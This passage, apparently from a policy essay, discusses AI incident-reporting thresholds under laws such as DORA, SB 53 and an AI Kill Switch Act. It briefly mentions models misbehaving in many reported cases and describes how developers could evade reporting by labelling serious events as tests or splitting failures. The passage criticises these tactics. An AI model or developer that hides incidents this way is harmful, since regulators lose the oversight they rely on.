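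If there are too many reports, officials could miss the important ones. Companies have reportedly seen tens of thousands of cases of models misbehaving, and a small state office could not read them all. DORA addresses this with numerical thresholds, and Gomez and colleagues address it with an alert as a middle option. Minor cases could go into a shared database in a standard format, so that officials investigate individual reports only when a case is severe or a pattern appears. Officials need the minor cases to spot patterns, which is a reason to collect them with little effort instead of excluding them.

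Any fixed threshold also gives companies a reason to stay just under it. A developer could describe a serious event as part of a test, since SB 53, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the AI Kill Switch Act all exclude some behaviour in tests. It could also split one failure into several small ones, or choose an easy evaluation of a dangerous capability. Counting related incidents together makes splitting less useful. Moran's exclusion is narrower than the Kill Switch Act's, because it doesn't apply if the behaviour suggests that the model would act the same way in ordinary use. Outside assessors could check how a company classifies its incidents. Regulators will still have to revise the thresholds as companies learn to work around them. American exchanges failed to revise theirs for more than eight years after 1988.
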